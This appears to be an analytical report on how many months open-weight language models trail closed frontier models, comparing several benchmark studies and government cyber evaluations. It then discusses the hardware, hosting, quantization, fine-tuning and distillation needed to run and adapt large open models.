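In November 2024, Epoch AI published a study of the lag. According to Time magazine, its researchers analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018, comparing open and closed models by training compute and on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Ben Cottier, who led the study, said the best open model performed as well as closed models had about a year earlier. Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, the same as in the calculation above.

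The one-year headline figure covers a wide range of results. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, gives Epoch AI's range as about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. According to a later Epoch AI text, copied on Longterm Wiki, the range applies to open-weight models of any size. With a range this wide, the average could be far off for a particular ability.

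Measured by training compute, open-weight models also took about 16 months to reach GPT-4's level. Epoch AI compared compute because models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly twice GPT-4's estimated total. Llama 3 70B, released three months earlier, had used less than a third as much as GPT-4. Mistral Large 2 came out the day after 405B, and Epoch AI lists about the same compute for it as for GPT-4.

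Estimates of the lag that rely on compute can be too long when developers learn to use compute more efficiently. Time notes that better algorithms sometimes let open models match closed ones with less compute. DeepSeek-V3, released a month after the study, is a clear example. A compute threshold would put it far behind GPT-4 despite its high scores.

Özcan and colleagues report that Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly. The one-year figure is for late 2024. Epoch AI has since used a different method and found an average lag of four months for early 2026.

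### A check on unusual coding tasks

Most of the evidence that 405B matched GPT-4 comes from well-known tests, which developers have a strong incentive to do well on. WeirdML is a much less familiar benchmark. In each of its 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, a model has to understand a dataset and write Python code that makes accurate predictions. The model gets five attempts per run, and only the most accurate counts. Each task's score is the average of its runs, usually five, and the final score is the average across tasks.

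*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML to test all the major older models its authors could find. Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to equal GPT-4, and it was released 406 days, or about 13 months, later. The GPT-4 in this comparison is the version of 13 June 2023, the earliest one still on OpenAI's API that could take in enough text for the tasks.

This catch-up time is shorter than Epoch AI's because it is counted from June. If the March version was equally good at coding, OpenAI had reached the threshold three months earlier and the catch-up time is again 497 days. Nobody can check this on WeirdML, because the March version could not handle the tasks. The analysis also used very little data, and its conclusions are tentative.

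Measured by METR's time horizons, open-weight models took slightly longer to match the original GPT-4. Qwen2.5-72B did so after 18 months. The results did not include Llama 3.1 405B, which might have reached that level in July.

These three results agree more closely than the tests' precision justifies. Developers released strong open-weight models on only a few dates in 2024, so the catch-up time could take only a few values: about 13 months for a model from April, 16 for July, 18 for September and 21 for December. The same model can be the first to match GPT-4 on two tests that measure ability quite differently.

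### SemiAnalysis's new tests of old models

Cloutier and colleagues revisited the question in August 2026 and reran most of the tests themselves. They used the software and settings of the time for the open-weight models and fixed API versions for the closed ones. Four benchmarks represent the period from 2022 to 2024: GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers.

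Scores on a hard test are lower and would otherwise count for less in an average. To correct for this, Cloutier and colleagues set the best result of the period to 100 and scaled the others to it. If the best model scores 80% on a test, one with 60% gets 75 points. The composite is the plain average over the four tests:

$$\text{composite} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} 100 \times \frac{s_i}{s_i^{\text{best}}}$$

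Here *s_i* is the model's score on test *i* and *s_i* with the label "best" is the highest score any model got on it.

| Model | Released | Weights | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | Closed | 75.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | Open | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Closed | 95.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 94.1 |

Cloutier and colleagues describe 405B as the model that closed the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much lower threshold than GPT-4. Their claim depends on which open-weight models they considered, and they concede that choosing a single best model for each moment is subjective. Mistral AI had already released Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024, and in Meta's tests it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on three of the four benchmarks (GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro).

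The 9.5-point gap between 405B and GPT-4o is hard to reconcile with Meta's results, which put the two models within about a point of each other on GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro. If those scores were right, 405B would have to trail by more than 35 points on TriviaQA to produce a 9.5-point gap in the average. More likely, 405B did worse in SemiAnalysis's runs than in Meta's on some of the other tests, or the two groups tested different versions of GPT-4o. The composites can rank the models roughly, but a difference of a few points is too small to establish when one model caught up with another.

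The same caution applies to DeepSeek-V3. Cloutier and colleagues say that it matched GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, although its composite score is 1.4 points lower. Under a strict threshold, it would not have caught up. A difference of less than six scaled points on one of the four tests would account for the whole gap.

### Does the catch-up time halve?

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and claim that the time open-weight models took to catch up halved with each one. In each era, they use a new set of tests to measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model. They report 8.5 months for reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-preview to DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. For the current generation, which is built to carry out long tasks with tools, they report 4.8 months, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi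 K2.6 by the Chinese company Moonshot.

The three catch-up times fit the claim, since twice 8.5 months is 17, close to the interval between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B. But they give only two ratios, and both depend on which models are compared. If Mixtral 8x22B closed the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the first catch-up took 13 months, and the time then fell by about a third to 8.5 months. In the current era, GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, took six months to pass GPT-5.2, OpenAI's rival to Opus 4.5. With that pair, the second fall was under 30%.

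The evidence that catch-up time shortened from one era to the next is stronger than the evidence that it halved. Cloutier and colleagues also compare the opening gaps, 35.8 points in the first era and 12.1 in the second, but each era has its own tests and its own 100-point mark, so a point does not represent the same difference in ability in both.

### How the version of GPT-4 changes the answer

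OpenAI kept releasing new versions under the GPT-4 name, and each had a later starting date.

| Closed model | Released | Open-weight model | Interval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months | Epoch AI's study |
| GPT-4 (0613) | June 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | 13 months | WeirdML |
| GPT-4 Turbo (0125) | January 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 6 months | Meta's benchmarks |
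| GPT-4o | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 months | SemiAnalysis's composite |

The six-month figure for GPT-4 Turbo can be misleading, because a catch-up time should start when any closed model first reached the threshold. On some tests, that was long before OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly lower on MMLU than the original GPT-4, so closed models had already reached its level in March 2023, and the catch-up time on MMLU is still 16 months. Six months is a fairer figure for coding, where GPT-4 Turbo scored far higher than the original. Even there, the catch-up time may be longer, because OpenAI's 2023 score for the original was for a base model.

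Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gets a much smaller number, 71 days, by working back from an open-weight model's release. He takes the model's score and finds the first closed model that had already matched or exceeded it. His scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. 405B was released 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

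Raschka's result shows that GPT-4o was the first closed model to score at least as high as 405B on this index. The original GPT-4 and the earlier versions of GPT-4 Turbo all scored lower. The result doesn't show that 405B caught up with GPT-4o in 71 days, because his rule accepts any closed model at or above 405B's score, and GPT-4o may have been well ahead. The 71 days and the 497 days are compatible because 405B came out long after GPT-4 but scored higher.

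### Closed rivals were slow too

The 16 months partly reflect how far OpenAI was ahead of everyone in 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024. Even Anthropic and Google, which had large budgets and kept their best models closed, took most of the 16 months that Meta needed to catch up. Open-weight models reached GPT-4's level only about four or five months after the first closed competitor passed it.

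OpenAI's priorities may have made catching up easier. Cloutier and colleagues argue that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, so the best closed models improved little during this period. This is only partly right, because Arena users clearly preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the original, and both Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were significantly better than GPT-4 on WeirdML before Meta released 405B.

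## Why do estimates of the lag differ, and did it keep shrinking?

The lag fell sharply between 2023 and January 2025. Since then it has stayed at a few months on public tests, and it is longer on tests whose questions developers cannot see. The published figures can look contradictory. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that open-weight models took 16 months to match GPT-4, but in October 2025 Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months since January 2023, a period that includes those 16 months.

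### How a three-month average can include GPT-4

The newer figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI plots two lines over time, one for the best closed score so far and one for the best open-weight score. At any given score, the horizontal distance between the lines is the time open-weight models took to get there. The published lag is the average of these distances:

$$\text{average lag} = \frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \big[t_{\text{open}}(s) - t_{\text{closed}}(s)\big]\,ds$$

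Here *t*(*s*) is the date when the first model of each kind reached the score *s*, and the average is taken over the scores from *a* to *b* that both lines cover. Every point on the index counts equally, so a long lag at a few scores has little effect if open-weight models were close behind at most others. In an invented example, a lag of 14 months over 2 points and 2 months over the next 14 points would average 3.5 months. Epoch AI's actual result was also 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

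The scores in the October 2025 edition show how unusual GPT-4 was. Each row pairs an open-weight model with a closed model that had already scored slightly higher.

| Open-weight model | Score | Closed model | Score | Closed model came out earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | 125 | GPT-4 (0314) | 126 | 14 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 128.1 | GPT-4o | 128.4 | 2 months |
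| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 132.3 | o1-preview | 134.6 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 139.6 | o1 | 140.6 | 5 months |

The best closed score rose only from 126 to 130 in the 15 months after GPT-4's release, so a developer that reached GPT-4's level was also close to the newest closed models. Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4 but only a month after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130. Epoch AI counts Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as level.

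It does so because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up if its score is not significantly lower, which is why DeepSeek-V2 counts as matching GPT-4 with one point less. Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than GPT-4 and needs no such allowance, so the index agrees fairly well with the 2024 study about GPT-4 itself. (It lists the June 2023 version separately, at 122 points.)

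### Points, months and where the count starts

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, so far that year. It compared the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same gap can therefore look like four months or more than eight, depending on how one converts points into time.

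Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows why the estimates differ. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 had come out 256 days earlier, so the lag is 8.4 months if it means the time taken to match GPT-5. It is 5.0 months if it means how long closed models had been better than the best open-weight one, since Gemini 3 Pro had come out 153 days earlier.

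Epoch AI's 2026 method is of the second kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months under this rule and six months under a stricter one, which requires the open-weight model's own score to be higher.

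Averaging the lag over every day also gives a larger number than measuring it only on release days. If an open-weight model arrives three months behind and no better one appears for two months, the lag grows from three months to five, and the daily average is four.

### Which date a lag belongs to

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which passed several of the same benchmark thresholds, 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025. An analyst plotting the lag over time still has to decide whether to date this 4.3-month lag to September or January.

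Dating the lag by the closed model's release measures how long people had to wait for an open-weight equivalent, but recent waits may not be over. Any finished wait for a closed model released last month must be very short, so the lag will seem to shrink even if nothing has changed. Dating the lag by the open-weight model's release avoids this bias because every gap it records has closed. It measures how far back one must go to find closed models as good as today's open-weight ones.

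The choice of date also changes the history of 2024. The 16-month lag belongs to March 2023 if we use the closed model's release date, and to July 2024 if we use the open-weight model's. In that same month, Llama 3.1 405B also came within weeks of the frontier on Epoch AI's index.

### Public and private tests

A 2026 study of 17 benchmarks, by the group that runs WeirdML, used the second kind of dating. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5 percentage points, and measured how much earlier a closed model had crossed each one than an open-weight model. This produced about 110 usable lags. Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The gap on both groups was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

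The two sets of tests have no benchmark in common but give a similar trend, which is some evidence that the trend is real. The difference in level suggests that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do, or filter test questions from their training data less carefully.

The data have several weaknesses:

- Many of the older scores come from the developers themselves. On GSM8K, about 70% are from developers' own reports, with varying numbers of examples in the prompt.
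- Few benchmarks had tested every important model. The group rejected a data point if an untested model would probably have crossed the threshold much sooner. It had Claude Opus 4.7 make these judgments and overruled it in several cases, always to admit data it had rejected.
- The first model to cross a threshold is often a lucky one. Since most benchmarks test more closed models, those have more chances to cross early by luck, which lengthens the measured lag.
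- To keep private questions secret, some testers run Chinese models on outside companies' servers under agreements not to store data. Faulty hosting can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing, so it would exaggerate the gap on private tests in particular.

A US government evaluation supports the view that the lag is longer on private tests than on public ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro soon after its release in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as closed models from two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones where DeepSeek did badly. The scores below are in per cent.

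| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | Public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Held back | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | Held back | 44 | 60 | 78 |

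DeepSeek V4 Pro scores within 5 points of Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and 16 or 17 points behind on the two with secret questions. But it also trails by 14 points on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so secrecy doesn't fully explain the larger gaps. Scores on the first three tests are also close to the maximum, which leaves less room for models to differ than on the other three.

CAISI combined its results with a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θ_i, each task *j* a difficulty δ_j, and the chance of success is

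$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

CAISI estimated the models' abilities by finding the values that best fit all the test results, giving equal weight to five fields. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine CAISI ran on V4 Pro, so it had about as much influence as the three mathematics tests combined.

In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, performed like GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. The drop from eight months to six may partly reflect the lack of an abstract-reasoning test in the new assessment. The new results also weaken the hosting explanation. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. Even so, GLM-5.2 scored only 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

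### Closed models the public cannot use

All these estimates depend on which closed models are counted. For instance, counting GPT-4 from the end of its training rather than its release adds about seven months to the open models' lag behind it. Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may be too low, partly because leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

The size of the gap also depends on whether the comparison includes models with restricted access. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and gave access only to selected partners. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the possible marks, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. GLM-5.2 was about 19 points behind GPT-5.5,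 which anyone can pay to use, and including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the gap.

### Did the lag keep shrinking after DeepSeek-R1?

Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 3.5 months for 2023 to 2025 and four months for early 2026. The difference is within the estimates' uncertainty, and one average is taken over scores while the other is taken over days. The two figures are only weak evidence that the lag grew, and no evidence that it kept shrinking.

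Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, measures the gap in percentage points across leading benchmarks. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that closed models led by 8.04 points in January 2024, by 0.5 in August 2024, soon after the release of Llama 3.1 405B, and by close to zero in February 2025, after DeepSeek-R1. By 2026 the lead had widened again to 3.3 points. The 17-benchmark study shows the same pattern, with the smallest gap at R1.

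A single index can show the opposite trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and compares each record-setting open-weight model with the earliest closed model that scored as high. The lag peaks at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then falls to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

The peak is doubtful because it treats V3 as equal to Claude 3 Opus, although V3 scored more than 5 points higher on Epoch AI's index and beat the newer GPT-4o on most of DeepSeek's tests. The Artificial Analysis index uses hard benchmarks chosen for current models, so models from 2023 and 2024 all score low, and a small difference between them can shift the lag by months. Cloutier and colleagues give this as a reason for using separate tests for each era. The estimate of 2.2 months for V4 Pro also differs from CAISI's estimate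 of eight months for the same model.

Dborin (2026) extended the falling trend on this index until the lag reached zero, which gave the date in his title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. He did not take the forecast seriously. When he repeated the calculation on all 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis publishes, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months throughout. Much of the apparent catching up came from coding.

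On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind. His figure for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 was 71 days. He uses a related index from Artificial Analysis, so this is not an exact test of Dborin's date, but the lag was clearly still above zero.

Mozilla's analysis of METR's time horizons invites a similar extrapolation. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a lag of 4.4 months in September 2026, with the horizon doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would gain

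$$\frac{5.5}{3.9} - 1 \approx 0.41 \text{ months of lag every month}$$

and would draw level in about 11 months. That would be a striking change after almost two years without a clear fall. The result depends on two fitted curves, and Mozilla's technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

### What happened to Llama 4

Neither of the two Llama 4 models that Meta released on 5 April 2025 became the best open-weight model. In 2024, Meta had seemed the company most likely to shorten the lag further, because it had just matched GPT-4 Turbo and was working on Llama 4. The stronger Llama 4 model, Maverick, has 133.5 points in Epoch AI's October 2025 table. DeepSeek's update of V3, released 12 days earlier and also not a reasoning model, has 136.2. OpenAI's o1-preview, released almost seven months before Maverick, has 134.6.

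Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Maverick with 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the compute it used for Llama 3.1 405B, yet Maverick scored 5 points higher. Meta had therefore improved its methods a great deal, but it had not published a model that used them with as much compute as the 405B.

Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, shows how much the lag depends on what companies choose to publish. It scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's newer table, 3.5 points more than Kimi K2.6, but the table lists it as available only through an API. If Meta had published the weights, the lag would have shrunk at once.

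The lag still shrank as expected, because of DeepSeek. R1 matched much of o1-preview's ability in 4.3 months, a quarter of the time open-weight models had needed to match GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues measure to R1's May 2025 update and get 8.5 months, which is still only about half the time needed for GPT-4.

Chinese developers have led among open-weight models since then. The 17-benchmark study repeated its analysis with Chinese models alone and got nearly the same lags from July 2024 onwards, so Western releases after Llama 3.1 405B made little difference to the result. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 were among the strongest open models in Mozilla's September assessment, and that Mistral AI's best entry ranked lower.

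Kimi K3's standing also depended on what was measured. In July 2026 it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The same month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyberattack tasks.

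### The lag in cyber skills

Governments track models' cyber skills separately because an attacker needs only those skills, however well the model does in other subjects. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. This held for GLM-5.2 at all four difficulty levels, from tasks for non-specialists to tasks for experts.

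AISI also built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a weaker closed model of similar age. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the skill to carry out the next step of the attack.

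Together these results give a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. This is the clearest sign that the lag kept shrinking after DeepSeek-R1, because AISI made both measurements. In CAISI's separate tests, GLM-5.2 matched the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, which is consistent with the lower end of the 4-to-7-month range.

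The shorter lag may not last. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever recorded, both in April 2026. It cautions that matching earlier models does not show how soon open-weight developers will match these two. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, Barry estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. He used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index, so the longer lag could come from the different tests as well as from the April jumps.

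Evidence about the lag also comes from outside benchmarks. In *SoK*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) collected documented cases of AI systems working on flaws in real software. By October 2025, systems could find flaws, prove they were real and repair them without human help. Open-weight models followed within months in finding and proving flaws, but the evidence does not show the same for repairs.

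## Who could run and adapt a GPT-4-level model once its weights were public?

Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, but few people had a machine that could run it, so most users reached it through a cloud company. By September 2024, a model small enough to run on a gaming computer had outscored a version of GPT-4 Turbo on two hard tests. Hardware requirements therefore fell much faster than the size of the 405B model suggests.

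### How much memory a model needs

A computer reads a model's active weights again for every token it writes. To run at a useful speed, it has to keep the weights in the fast memory attached to its AI chips. With *N* parameters and *b* bits for each, the weights take up

$$\text{memory in bytes} = N \times \frac{b}{8}$$

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A typical AI server in 2024 had eight Nvidia chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 in all, so the model needed two servers. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 405 gigabytes and fit on one. Meta made an 8-bit version itself so that companies could run the model on a single server.

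| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Smallest set-up at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB | Five 80 GB chips |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB | Three 80 GB chips |
| Mistral Large 2 | 246 GB | 123 GB | 62 GB | One 80 GB chip |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 GB | 72 GB | 36 GB | One 80 GB chip |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 93 GB | 47 GB | 23 GB | A 32 GB gaming card |
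| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | A laptop |

DeepSeek-V3 does less than a tenth of the 405B model's arithmetic per token, but it needs more memory. Even with its weights stored at 8 bits each, it doesn't fit on a server with 640 gigabytes of memory.

The table covers only the weights. The model also needs memory to store attention's record of the text so far, which takes 516 kilobytes per token in Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of the maximum 128,000 tokens needs 66 gigabytes for this record. With the weights at 8 bits, the server has at most 235 gigabytes left, enough for three such conversations at once or a couple of hundred short ones.

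At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to estimate the cost of its training run, an eight-chip server costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year. Many companies and university departments could afford that, but hardly any individuals could. Meta said in its announcement that developers can run Llama "locally on a laptop", which is realistic for the 8B model but not for the 405B.

### Quantization and its cost

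Storing each weight in fewer bits is called quantization. In the simplest version, the software chooses a step size *s*, divides each weight *w* by it, and keeps only the nearest whole number *q*:

$$q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad w \approx s \times q$$

Eight bits can represent 256 values and four bits only 16. If a group of weights runs from −0.1 to 0.1, evenly spaced values are about 0.0008 apart with 8 bits and 0.013 apart with 4. The largest possible rounding error is half that gap, so it is 17 times as large with 4 bits.

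Many of these rounding errors cancel out, because each output of a layer adds up thousands of products. One unusually large weight can do more damage, because it stretches the range and makes the steps coarser for every other weight in its group. Quantization software therefore gives each small group of weights its own step size. Meta used an 8-bit format whose values lie closer together near zero, where most weights are.

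*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 8-bit version performed about as well as the 16-bit one on standard benchmarks. But Meta found that those benchmarks could miss serious errors. Without one of its safeguards, the model occasionally wrote corrupted answers and still scored high. Meta then had a reward model rate 100,000 answers from the 8-bit and 16-bit versions, and the ratings hardly differed. Meta left the attention layers at 16 bits, so its 8-bit version takes up somewhat more than 405 gigabytes.

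Those results do not hold at 4 bits, where the loss in quality depends on the model, the task and the rounding method. A 4-bit copy run at home will probably do somewhat worse than the published scores, which usually come from versions with more bits.

### Cloud hosting

On the day of the release, Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* predicted that most developers would use a hosted service. Meta had arranged for more than 25 partners, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Databricks and Nvidia, to offer services for the new models that day.

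Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, added the 405B model to its Cortex AI service. It showed how a business could summarise a table of customer feedback with one command in SQL, the standard language for databases. The business already kept its data with Snowflake, so it did not have to send the feedback to another AI company. At first, Snowflake offered the model in only one Amazon data-centre region, in the western United States.

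Someone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting provider depends on that provider, much as a GPT-4 customer depended on OpenAI, but can change providers and keep the same model. Meta's developer guide describes moving to Groq, a provider that makes its own AI chips, in three steps: replace the API key, change the web address, and start building.

Competition between hosts also holds prices down, because any company with the weights and enough chips can offer the same model for less. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open-weight models available for 70% to 90% less than equally capable closed models. Hosts can charge little partly because many customers share each server, while a firm with its own server pays for the hours when nobody uses it.

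### Private servers

In its announcement, Meta names Dell as a supplier of systems for running the model on premises, an option for organisations that can't send their data to any outside company.

There is little public information about private use. The closest example in Meta's announcement is a Brazilian health non-profit that used an earlier Llama model to help hospitals organise information about patients' stays. Meta says the work was "data secure" but doesn't say whose servers the model ran on.

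CAISI's 2026 test of GLM-5.2 is a clearer case, though the model is much newer. CAISI ran it on its own servers, so it didn't have to send its unpublished test questions to the model's Chinese developer.

### Fine-tuning

Changing a model takes more memory than running it. In a common set-up, training needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for the direction in which it should change, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and a running record of past changes. For Llama 3.1 405B, that comes to

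$$405 \times 10^9 \times 16 \approx 6.5 \text{ terabytes}$$

or at least 81 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few organisations outside the large AI companies would take on such a job.

Low-rank adaptation is a much cheaper method. The developer leaves the original weight matrix *W* as it is and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A square matrix with 16,384 rows and columns has 268 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they have about 524,000 weights together, or 0.2% as many. Only these need the extra memory for training, but the machine still has to hold the whole original model. The method works better for changing a model's style, format or specialism than for teaching it a lot of new knowledge.

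Most outside developers have worked with smaller models. For example, training on software repair raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's solve rate sixfold. Meta also mentions in its announcement a version of Llama adapted for medicine to help guide clinical decisions.

GPT-4 customers could fine-tune too, but only through OpenAI and only as long as OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI plans to stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs from any customer on 6 January 2027.

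### Distillation

Distillation lets people benefit from a large model, the teacher, without running it every day. The teacher answers each training prompt once, and the developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the answers. An 8B student does about a fiftieth of the 405B model's arithmetic per token. A developer who holds the teacher's weights can also record the probability it gave to every possible next token, which gives the student more information than the chosen token alone.

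Once Meta's July 2024 licence allowed others to distil the 405B model, Nvidia and other partners offered ready-made tools for the job.

In January 2025, DeepSeek carried out one of the best-known distillations by training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI lists scores for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after this training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's chat version | Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 |
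|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 47% | 62% |
| MMLU-Pro | 70% | 74% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 26 | 41 |

The distilled model answers about 30 more of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly. It is no larger, so it fits on the same hardware, but it takes longer to answer because it writes out a long chain of reasoning first. The much smaller gain on MMLU-Pro suggests that training on R1's answers improved the model's reasoning on hard problems more than its knowledge of facts.

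### How soon a gaming computer could match the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models that could run on a home computer matched the leading closed models of each period after a lag of 6 to 12 months. It considered models small enough for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that sold for under $2,500, and compared performance using GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis index and Arena ratings.

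The largest models in the comparison have about 33 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, they would need 66 gigabytes of memory, and the RTX 5090 has 32, so a home user has to quantize them. At 4 bits they take up about 17 gigabytes, which also fits on the RTX 5090's 24-gigabyte predecessor.

The lag depends on the measure. The next table, based on Epoch AI's data, shows the first small open-weight model to score at least as high as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

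| Measure | GPT-4o | First small model to match it | Its score | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 49% | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 56% | 6.5 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 30 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 32 | 6.5 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 74% | R1 distilled into Qwen 14B and 32B | 74% | 8 months |
| Arena rating | 1343 | Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 1363 | 10 months |

Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview beat GPT-4o by 7 points on GPQA Diamond, but its Arena rating of 1169 was 174 points below GPT-4o's. With that gap, users would be expected to prefer its answer about 27% of the time. It also rated 106 points below the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

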